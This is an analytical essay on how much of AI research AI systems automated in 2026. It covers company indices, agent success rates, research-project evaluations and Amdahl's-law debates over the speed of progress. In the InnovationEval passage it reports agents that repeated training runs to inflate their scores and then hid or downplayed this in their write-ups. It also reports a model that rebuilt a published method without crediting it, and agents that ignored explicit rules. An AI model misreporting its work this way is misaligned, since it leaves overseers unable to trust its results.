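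These examples show that a gap remains, but not that it is stable. Whether it is shrinking much can depend on how it is measured. On Vending-Bench 2, models closed about 15% of the gap to a good human in dollars. But the human's total went from sixty times theirs to six times, which closes more than half the gap on a logarithmic scale. Running a café also differs from running a laboratory. Both require long-term planning and noticing what matters, so the comparison is most useful for those skills, but AI's failures on open-ended research are more direct evidence.

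### What data would show whether jaggedness is shrinking

Wiblin considers how quickly AI progresses on messy tasks relative to clean ones to be one of the most important open questions in AI forecasting, and says no existing evaluation can answer it. Part of the difficulty is the lack of a common unit, since a 10% gain in code tests isn't comparable to a 10% gain in shop profits. The z-scores that Morris and colleagues propose would help, because they measure both gains relative to how much people differ from one another. But z-scores require results from many people on every task, which are easy to collect for a puzzle and very expensive to collect for a six-month research project.

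The choice of tasks can also determine the result in advance. AI will always seem to have a glaring weakness if test designers replace each solved test with a new one that AI fails, as ARC Prize does on purpose. If they keep the old tests, models will reach the maximum score on one after another, and their abilities will look steadily more even. The fall in J in the Gemini example comes mostly from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, one of the tests that ARC Prize believes models had in effect trained on. A fair series would test each new generation of models under the same conditions on a fixed sample of real research tasks, chosen without regard to how well AI does on them. The results would include the lowest scores as well as J.

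Nobody seems to have published such a series. In January 2026 Morris and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet measured jaggedness, and left measuring real models to future work. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line to models' scores on a coding test and a science test, and uses each model's distance from the line to show whether it is relatively better at coding or science. This can reveal a shift from one release to the next, as such a series would, but it compares models with each other instead of with people, and both tests are easy to score.

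*FrontierCS 2* (2026) has more suitable data, because it compares AI agents with a human solution on each of a set of computer science research and development tasks. It then reduces each agent's results to one strength score, which hides how unevenly the agent performs across tasks, a problem *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes with such indices in general. The results for each task could show which tasks lag, but they would not give a z-score, because one human solution per task doesn't show how much people vary.

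Laboratories can test research judgement better than outsiders can, because they have the unpublished experiment results that such a test needs. A laboratory could ask several researchers from other teams, and then each new model, to choose between the same past experiments. After three or four model generations, it would know how far its models were behind its researchers on this one task, and how fast they were catching up.

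## Which AI research tasks still need people in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and other researchers reported how well AI agents did on whole research projects. The company figures cover thousands of tasks, but outsiders mostly can't check them. The outside tests cover only a few projects, but in much more detail.

### Anthropic's automation index

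Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of each kind of research task Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types. The index uses the 378 most detailed types, weighted by staff time. One instance of Claude investigated how staff do each task and how much AI contributes, and a separate instance then rated the task on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

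Mint reports that in August 2026 over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of a task. The share at AL4, where Claude does most of the task under supervision, was 26%, up from under 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5, which is full autonomy.

People therefore still took part in every kind of task that Anthropic measured, so the company had not yet reached the last few percent of the work. Suppose, as a rough guess, that people still put in 10% of the original hours on tasks at AL4, 50% at AL3 and 80% below that. The human share would then be 43% and the Amdahl ceiling 2.3. Even with much more optimistic guesses of 5%, 20% and 50%, the ceiling would be only about 5.

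Nearly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, one level below AL4. That level includes tasks where a researcher only has to join up finished pieces and tasks where she makes every decision. The rise in the AL4 share could mean that research tasks are advancing together, but the work at AL3 may not all follow soon because it varies so much.

Suppose the tasks lie along a bell curve of automation and all advance at the same speed. Every task would have to rise by 1.7 standard deviations for the share above AL4 to go from 1% to 26% in six months. At that speed, 90% of the work would be at AL4 by about March 2027, and 99% by July. Alternatively, the first 26% may consist mostly of tasks with quick automatic checks, in which case growth will slow long before 90%. Two data points are consistent with either explanation. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, which would help to decide between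 them, but no second edition seems to have appeared by late November 2026.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure AI's share of research work, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The resulting errors could go in either direction. Claude's contributions leave transcripts, while a solution that a researcher thinks of on the way home leaves no record, so ratings based on documents may overstate Claude's part. But weighting tasks by current staff time understates how much of the original work AI has taken over, because staff move to the tasks that remain. The task list also dates from July, so it misses any work that had disappeared by then.

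The Indian Express reports that METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic found staff using Claude mainly as a research assistant, with people in control. This is consistent with an index that has nothing at AL5. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, which counts against the last tasks being automated slowly.

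Outsiders can't check this conclusion, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warning that its measure of progress covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate how much the models have improved. A bottleneck in judgement would be least visible in those tasks.

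### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates the share of tasks assigned by researchers that the company's agents completed on their own.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can roughly compare these figures with METR's curves by assuming that a typical task is near the middle of its range. The slope for October is then about 0.66, which is close to the 0.77 typical of METR's tests and much steeper than the 0.12 for MIT's office tasks. By this measure, real laboratory work looks more like METR's tests than like office work.

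On the same assumption, the 50% time horizon at OpenAI rose from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October. It doubled in roughly five months, nearly as fast as METR's trend, but from a much lower level. METR measured 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. The 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimate is weak because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table, but it agrees with Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's data. Naam sees the same gap between benchmarks and real work in figures from Google.

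Success rates also vary widely between activities. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI's page, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press summary.

| Activity | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Watching training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
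| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Part of this spread may come from task length, since checking on a training run could take an hour and changing the software that serves millions of users could take days. But launching a run and watching it have very different rates, even though they are steps in the same job. If a person has to launch the run, the job still needs a person, even if an agent then watches the run all night.

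Some human work at OpenAI has already shrunk. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that fewer people attended the office hours that teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Traffic also fell on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

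The rise in success rates is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstate it if they learn to delegate only what agents do well. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

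The method also favours tasks with clear outcomes. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. In research, these cases often matter most, such as an experiment whose result could be a discovery or a mistake. Some of the September successes also included human work, since people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

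Success rates are weak evidence of how well agents can set research direction, because researchers rarely delegate that work to them. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research task and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total in August. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

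OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text, credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

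These recollections are few, and people may well overrate their own part. Still, the shift between two models released about two months apart suggests that AI is taking over the work of having ideas gradually rather than all at once. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff about what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as a full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, this corresponds to automating around 40% of the work. The 1.7-fold estimate is much lower than the 12-fold gain that some Anthropic staff reported. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence,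 but both companies' data suggest that people still do a large part of the work.

### Whole research projects

An agent can do well on separate tasks and still fail to combine the results into a finding. Two groups tested this by giving agents a research problem that people had already solved but the agents had never seen.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new machine-learning technique for improving a model's post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers teach it to be useful. Epoch AI compared the agents' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The agents had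 to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, analyse the results and try again.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure was only 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models also overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its repeats. Both models had noted in their private reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Epoch AI's researchers therefore had to check every result, which uses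 up some of the human time that agents are supposed to save.

Owen and Bye also report results for two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments. In another run, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole problem.

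In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the main research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers supplied the questions, and agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them and write their own papers, a method called shadow evaluation. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

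The research team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes five kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of evidence | Proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly rejected them because of results from low-quality or synthetic data |
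| Little backtracking | Dropped their most ambitious goals on the first day and never fundamentally changed approach afterwards |
| Poor use of resources | Finished with over half of the budget for AI models unspent and hours to spare, although they could track their spending and had encouragement to use it |
| Weak response to criticism | Added caveats to existing findings instead of fixing the problems, and kept going in unpromising directions |
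| Ignored instructions | Broke explicit rules on time for exploration, how often to get reviews, and the length of the paper |

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The essay acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that they recruited collaborators with different views partly for this reason. InnovationEval has an objective score, so it depends less on reviewers' preferences, but it uses only one human invention. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been very fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

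A preliminary result from METR (2026) suggests that having a single clear measure of success doesn't always make agents do much better on a project. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than $10,000 on agents and put their "expenditure horizon", a measure of progress in dollars instead of hours, at between zero and $3,000. If that means the agents' results were worth at most $3,000 of human effort, they found an improvement of about 1% at best.

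Andrej Karpathy got better results when an agent found useful adjustments to his own small model overnight. This may be because many skilled people had already competed to speed up NanoGPT and had found the easy improvements. A frontier laboratory is in a similar position to NanoGPT, since several hundred researchers may already have looked for the obvious gains. An objective score helps an agent recognize an improvement, but it helps little in deciding where to look once the obvious ideas have run out.

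### The current list of residual tasks

A complete list of the tasks that still need people would require a common inventory of what AI research involves, and Epoch AI offers its task list as a first version. Its researchers rated how far current AI automates each task, but only from their own impressions. People disagree about how soon AI will be able to do tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, so the researchers deliberately divided these tasks more finely than others. They expect to have missed some tasks and described others badly.

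OpenAI and Anthropic have each used part of the proposal, but their results aren't comparable. Anthropic gives each of its own categories a level of automation, while OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at the tasks they get. To calculate the automated share, a laboratory would have to record how many hours each task on the common list would take without AI and how many hours people still spend on it.

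*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The list below therefore covers only work that companies have described or outsiders have tested.

| Residual task | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Setting priorities and allocating computing power | OpenAI's staff do this, and planning is a minimal part of its agents' output |
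| Finding ideas good enough for the next large model | OpenAI's researchers mostly credit people; no agent in InnovationEval invented a method comparable to SDPO |
| Deciding when to persist with an idea and when to drop it | Agents in the shadow evaluations dropped good directions early and kept to poor ones; Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO |
| Checking whether a result is real and the write-up honest | Agents in InnovationEval reported chance gains as improvements |
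| Judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing | OpenAI's staff think people are still better at this |
| Writing software that runs finished models | Agents succeed 25% of the time |
| Building environments for training and testing | Agents succeed 29% of the time |
| Launching training runs | Agents succeed 35% of the time |
| Steering agents through long tasks | People stepped in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI |
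| Deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system | People decide, though perhaps partly by choice |

The engineering tasks in this list seem to contradict the shadow evaluations, where agents did all the engineering. This is probably because "engineering" covers very different kinds of work. Code for a new experiment can be short and self-contained, and a mistake in it wastes only one run. The software that serves a company's models is large and private, and a mistake in it can affect every user. Some engineering may therefore stay with people longer than some research, so Anthropic's distinction between the two is too coarse to predict the order in which tasks will be automated.

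The list is also likely to change. The AI as Normal Technology essay points out that researchers often can't see a bottleneck until they have removed the ones before it. Few people knew how important training environments were until developers found they could improve models' reasoning with them. Training environments are now on the list, with a success rate of 29%. METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic has the same limitation, because it covers only the obstacles that were visible in October 2026.

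### One missing skill or several

The remaining tasks could be automated at around the same time if they all depend on one skill that AI lacks. Research judgement is the obvious candidate. Researchers use it to choose a direction, drop it at the right time, recognise when a good score is only noise and decide whether a method deserves a large training run. Each of these requires estimating how much a piece of evidence should count, so a model that got better at such estimates should improve at all of them. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers see a similar gap, saying that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

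Several findings don't fit this explanation. Even when the models in InnovationEval had a good idea to work from, in the SDPO paper, they couldn't match its results. Poor judgement may have contributed, as when Claude Fable 5.1 gave up too soon, but Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them. The low success rates for inference software and training environments also seem to reflect a lack of experience with large private systems more than a lack of taste.

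In other cases, agents judged correctly but failed to act on their judgement. In the shadow evaluations, their own AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. In InnovationEval, the models repeated runs despite judging that this would be misleading. Better judgement alone would not have fixed either problem. The first looks like a failure to change course, and the second may come from training that rewards high scores more reliably than honest ones.

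The unspent budgets and ignored instructions may also have come from the software around the agent's model, which keeps notes, tracks the budget and decides when to ask for a review. A reader of the essay argued that this software, not the model, caused many of the failures. If so, a laboratory could fix them without any further training. The shadow evaluation team plans to try better software, but its members disagree about why the agents responded poorly to criticism. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had become locked into their early conclusions and couldn't use feedback.

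On balance, the evidence suggests that several obstacles keep these tasks from being automated, and that the largest group of tasks depends on research judgement. The number of separate obstacles affects how long the last tasks take to automate. Suppose there are four, each with the same chance of being overcome every month and each lasting a year on average. If all four depend on the same skill, AI overcomes them together, after a year on average. If they are independent, AI overcomes the last one after about two years and one month on average, including an average of one year when it is the only obstacle left and the speed of research depends on a single kind of human work.

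However, the obstacles probably won't fall in a random order. Laboratories can train models more directly on inference code and training environments, which they can test, than on choices of research direction. If the engineering gaps close first, the remaining tasks will mostly be ones that need judgement. Those could then be automated close together, even though today's tasks still need people for several different reasons. Automation would be slow and uneven in the middle of the process and quick at the end. This depends on judgement being a single skill, and there are too few results so far to show whether it is.

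Repeating the same tests on new models would help show whether judgement is one skill or several. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat InnovationEval, and the shadow evaluation team plans regular rounds. If judgement is one skill, a model that chooses better directions should also backtrack at better times and be less easily misled by noise. If models improve at one of these and not the others, even the tasks that seem to need judgement are likely to be automated one by one.

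## How laboratories and AI systems could close or bypass the remaining tasks

There are several ways AI research could stop depending on people sooner than the difficulty of the remaining tasks suggests. A laboratory can train its models specifically for those tasks, and AI that already does most of the research can help build models that do the rest. Researchers can also move to work where the skills AI lacks matter less, or use AI's strengths to make up for the missing skills.

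### Training aimed at whatever holds research back

Under Amdahl's law, a laboratory has more reason to work on the last tasks as people's share of the work shrinks. When people do 10% of the work, handing one more percentage point to AI raises the maximum speedup from 10x to about 11x. When they do 2%, it raises the maximum from 50x to 100x. Mollick expects companies to concentrate on such lagging abilities. Paleka, in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that they already do, because AI research is the one job that every serious competitor is trying to automate.

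Paleka concludes that automation will be steadier in AI research than in other intellectual work. If there were an easy way to automate a research task, some laboratory would probably have found it, so delays reflect difficulty. Teachers and fiction writers may see more abrupt change, because companies have hardly tried to automate their work yet. On this view, targeted training shortens the list of remaining tasks but also makes a sudden finish less likely, since the last tasks will be ones that laboratories have already tried hard to automate. Paleka also expects the remaining abilities to be more specialised and less related to each other than those that improved together when companies scaled up training on internet text. He gives no measurements for this.

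To train a model on a task, a laboratory needs an environment, meaning a set of practice problems with a way to score the attempts. OpenAI's agents succeed at only 29% of the tasks involved in building environments, so targeted training depends on work that itself still needs people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that developers are only beginning to learn how to build better environments, and that AI could help design them.

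Long tasks are hard to train for even in programming. In a reply to Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that a program can quickly check a few hours of coding, but a project that takes months has few intermediate results that a program can score. The goals of such projects are often vague as well. His intuition is therefore that AI will master long coding projects only shortly before it masters the fuzzier research skills, which would put the thresholds for automating the remaining tasks close together.

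People also disagree about whether a laboratory can train a model to do research without making it good at nearly everything. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Habryka asked three forecasters about this. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought AI could speed up AI research without matching people at applying skills to new situations, because companies could train it directly for machine-learning engineering. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI expected lasting deficiencies, such as losing track during long reasoning and poor intuitions about which directions are promising. The shadow evaluations of 2026 partly support both views, since the agents did all the engineering but chose their directions badly.

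Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a researcher's job depends on acting independently, handling different kinds of media and staying coherent over long stretches of work. An AI system with these abilities could do most other jobs too. If so, training AI only for research could greatly increase the share of research tasks that are automated, but could not automate them all.

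### Automated research that automates more research

Tadepalli's model includes a feedback loop in which more capable AI automates more tasks and so speeds up the next gain in capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is at present. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

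Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency rises when training a model to a given level takes less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. For the product to exceed 1, each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%.

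The recent figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

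Some Anthropic staff later reported a 12-fold gain, which would be about 17% per point if spread over the same 16 ECI points. But they were probably using a more capable model than Opus 4.8, and two or three extra points would lower the figure to about 15% or less. Staff estimates also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because labour is only one of its inputs. So the loop may be near the threshold, but the data are too poor to tell.

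Even a loop below the threshold speeds up progress. At 9% a point, the product is about 0.56. If a laboratory increases its research effort by 1%, the resulting gain in AI capability eventually adds another 0.56%, which adds 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The loop would then more than double the long-run effect of new researchers and chips, but it would not sustain an acceleration by itself.

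The loop may also accelerate some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Of the two, only narrow capability enters their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Broad capability might not accelerate with it if better algorithms improved it less and less, for instance because the right training data were scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in tasks that are easy to verify, such as software and mathematics.

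They suggest that research could divide in the same way. AI might become very good at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at finding major breakthroughs or developing "taste". The loop would then speed up the work AI already does well and leave the tasks that need judgement to people. A narrow system might still discover by chance something that closes the gap, such as an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning while people use it. This is speculative, and there is no evidence yet of how likely it is.

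### Moving to work that AI can do

Suppose a laboratory divides its effort equally between two lines of research, and AI speeds up the first by a factor of 30 but doesn't help with the second. If every new model requires both in fixed proportion, the work takes 0.5/30 + 0.5, or about 0.517, of the original time, so research goes about 1.9 times as fast. If either line alone can deliver the same improvements, researchers can abandon the second and go up to 30 times as fast.

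Cases in between depend on the substitution elasticity σ between the two lines:

speedup = (0.5 × 30^(σ − 1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ − 1))

| Substitution elasticity σ between the two lines | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportion) | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 (limiting value) | 5.5 |
| 2 | 15.5 |
| Unlimited (either will do) | 30 |

The second line remains as hard to automate as before in every row. In the last one, nobody needs to do it.

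These figures leave out diminishing returns. When everyone moves to the same line of research, they duplicate each other's work and use up the easy ideas. If progress on each line grows with effort to the power of 0.7, the speedup in the last row falls from 30 to about 9, and at a power of 0.5, to about 4. Switching to work that AI can do is therefore very valuable only if that work has plenty of good ideas left.

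The possibility of switching is a reason not to forecast research speed just from the date when AI can complete whole projects alone. Paleka also rejects that method, in *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding than everywhere else?*

One person replying to Newman argues that AI could avoid experiments that take months, just as people built aeroplanes without using any method as slow as evolution, which takes millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal. AI could train many very small models, learn what works, and then need only one or two large training runs. Newman answers that producing a leading model involves many activities besides finding algorithms, and that lessons from small models may improve only some aspects of a large one.

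Some evidence supports Newman. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithmic progress in pre-training was 2.5 times a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5 times at small scale. So many of the best ideas seem to help mainly in large models, where testing them is expensive. But laboratories were building ever larger models and had little reason to search for ideas that work best at small scale, which could explain the difference.

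### Making up for a weak skill with a strong one

The authors of *AI 2027* consider an AI system that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2. But if the better-chosen experiments also teach researchers more, progress can exceed that limit. Let q be how much more an average experiment contributes than before. Then

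speedup = q / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the automated share and s is how much faster AI does its part. With 90% of the work automated and a very large s, a q of 3 raises the maximum speedup from 10 to 30.

One of Newman's critics tries to estimate how large q could become. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company gets ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as the median employee does. An AI system two further tenfold steps above the best employee would get 100 times as much out of it as that employee. He thinks this is plausible because he sees no sign of returns slowing down within the human range, but the assumption that they continue beyond it is also a guess.

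Newman objects that AI research includes many different activities, so overall progress isn't simply the quality of experiments multiplied by their speed. He also expects AI to learn to carry out experiments before it learns to choose good ones. If so, skill at choosing experiments would come too late to make up for earlier weaknesses. Lifland expects the delay to be short, and regards research taste as a multiplier that doesn't depend on many separate skills. In 2026 tests, agents were much better at engineering than at judgement, but those results don't show how long the gap will last.

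For now, laboratories mostly have to make up for agents' weak judgement by having them try many ideas and keep the ones that work. This requires enough chips to test the ideas and a reliable way to recognise the good ones. Newman accepts that speed and scale can partly replace quality, but he thinks very high speedups would require that substitution to keep working across nearly all activities without serious diminishing returns.

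Becoming vastly better than people at something would also help AI close or bypass the remaining tasks. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, published soon after *AI 2027*, reported no sign that training in a narrow field was making language models far stronger than any person, as it had with the Go program AlphaGo. That judgement looks less secure for mathematics now that an OpenAI model has disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Research direction is still much harder to score than a proof or a game.

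### Why a burst of progress may fade

AI will probably help with some parts of model training before others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of a lasting acceleration. Suppose training involves two necessary processes with efficiencies A1 and A2. The computing cost of each is one divided by its efficiency, and the costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

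Overall efficiency is A = A1A2/(A1 + A2). AI improves A2, the efficiency of the second process, but not A1. A small percentage rise in A2 raises A by A1/(A1 + A2) times that percentage, and this fraction is also the second process's share of total cost. As A2 rises, the share shrinks, so further percentage improvements in A2 raise A by less.

In the table, both processes start at half of the total cost, and AI makes the second one three times as efficient every year.

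| Year | Efficiency of the second process | Its share of the cost | Overall efficiency | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 1.80 | 20% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 1.93 | 7% |
| 4 | 81 | 1.2% | 1.98 | 2% |

Overall efficiency never quite doubles, however much the second process improves. Amdahl's law applies here too, with computing costs in place of working hours. If people keep improving the first process, growth slows to the pace of their improvements instead of stopping.

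The feedback loop also weakens, because AI's gains on the second process now barely raise its overall capability and so do little to help with the next gain. In the limit, growth could keep accelerating only if a 1% improvement in the second process sped up further discoveries about it by more than 2%. The corresponding figure in traditional industries is well below 1%.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, its speed can at most double. If it accounts for half of training time, doubling its speed makes training only a third more efficient.

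AI will probably help early with kernels, because testing a faster one takes few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to verify, such as running finished models more efficiently, than with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. The first large gains from automated research could therefore be fast but limited. METR's agents may already have had a similar problem in the NanoGPT contest.

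The example's arithmetic is exact, but nobody has published data on which parts of training benefit most from AI. The example also assumes that the laboratory doesn't redirect its effort. By year two the first process accounts for 90% of the cost, so a sensible laboratory would put most of its effort there. If it could soon train AI to improve that process too, progress would come in a series of bursts, separated by the time needed to automate each new bottleneck.

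### Newman's argument and the replies

Newman argues against the very fast progress in *AI 2027*, where speedups eventually reach 2,000 times. He says speedups that large require AI to accelerate almost every detail of the work, since unaccelerated steps often become a problem when engineers try to make a complex system just twice as fast. The list of steps also grows, because new uses and new forms of post-training require new data, tests and experts. Removing one limit therefore tends to reveal another. This argument is based on general experience with complex systems, although the recent importance of training environments is a real example from AI.

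Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scenario's milestones already cover the weakest necessary skill. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach.

Another critic, in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, pointed out that people's weakest task limits them too. Suppose research consists of 200 tasks, and people need a year for each of 199 and a hundred years for the last. If AI takes twice as long as people on some of the 199 but is a hundred times faster on the last, it finishes the research in two years, while people need a hundred.

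The example works only if the tasks run side by side. If they run one after another and AI is half as fast at all 199, people need 299 years and AI needs 399. Newman replied that human research doesn't depend so heavily on a single slow task, and asked which task that would be. The critic's point is logically sound, but it doesn't matter in practice until someone identifies such a task.

The next disagreement was about the ceiling of 100 that Newman had derived from activities making up 1% of the work. A critic answered that AI only has to match people at those activities, and that if it also runs 30 times as fast as a person, the ceiling rises to 3,000. That is correct once AI can do the remaining tasks. Newman was thinking of the period before then, when AI's work on some tasks is too poor to use and running more copies doesn't help. The real disagreement was about how long this period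 lasts, and neither side had data on it.

A critic used two thought experiments to argue that Newman's argument proves too much. In one, the thousand best mathematicians are each copied a billion times and run a thousand times as fast. Mathematics would presumably advance more than a thousand times as fast, even though it too involves many kinds of task. The critic concluded that only a shortage of computing power for experiments could make AI research different.

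The other compares OpenAI with an imagined company that has as much computing power but only 300 researchers, all of average ability and a hundred times slower than normal. That company would surely progress far more slowly than OpenAI, so one with many faster and better researchers should progress far more quickly. But this doesn't follow if research needs labour and chips in fixed proportion. Cutting labour a hundredfold would then make research up to a hundred times slower, while increasing it a hundredfold would achieve nothing once the chips were fully used. The commenter doubts that the asymmetry is so strong. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of how easily chips and researchers replace each other don't settle the question.

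Newman still found the highest speedups hard to believe, but admitted that his intuition could be wrong and that he had no strong evidence. He wanted a full account of what goes into building a model, and data on how fast AI improves at messy tasks. Epoch AI's task list is a first version of that account, but there is still little data on progress at messy tasks.

### A day from 99% to full automation

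Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has predicted that AI research will go from 99% automatable to actually automated in about one day. In that time, a laboratory would have to start using AI for every task AI can already do and also deal with the last 1%.

Critics of the prediction argue that no organisation changes so fast. They say software could already handle almost all the legal work of transferring a house, yet law firms still employ people to do it. The reply is that an AI laboratory will have been automating its research gradually for years and will have little left to change. Anthropic's figures support this, since AI already does at least large parts of the task in over 90% of the company's research work. Kokotajlo also forecast, in the dialogue *AI Timelines*, which Habryka published, that by the time AI can replace a remote engineer, it will be able to do most of the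 work of fitting itself into a company. A later review judged the discussion sound overall but his predictions for 2024 somewhat too aggressive.

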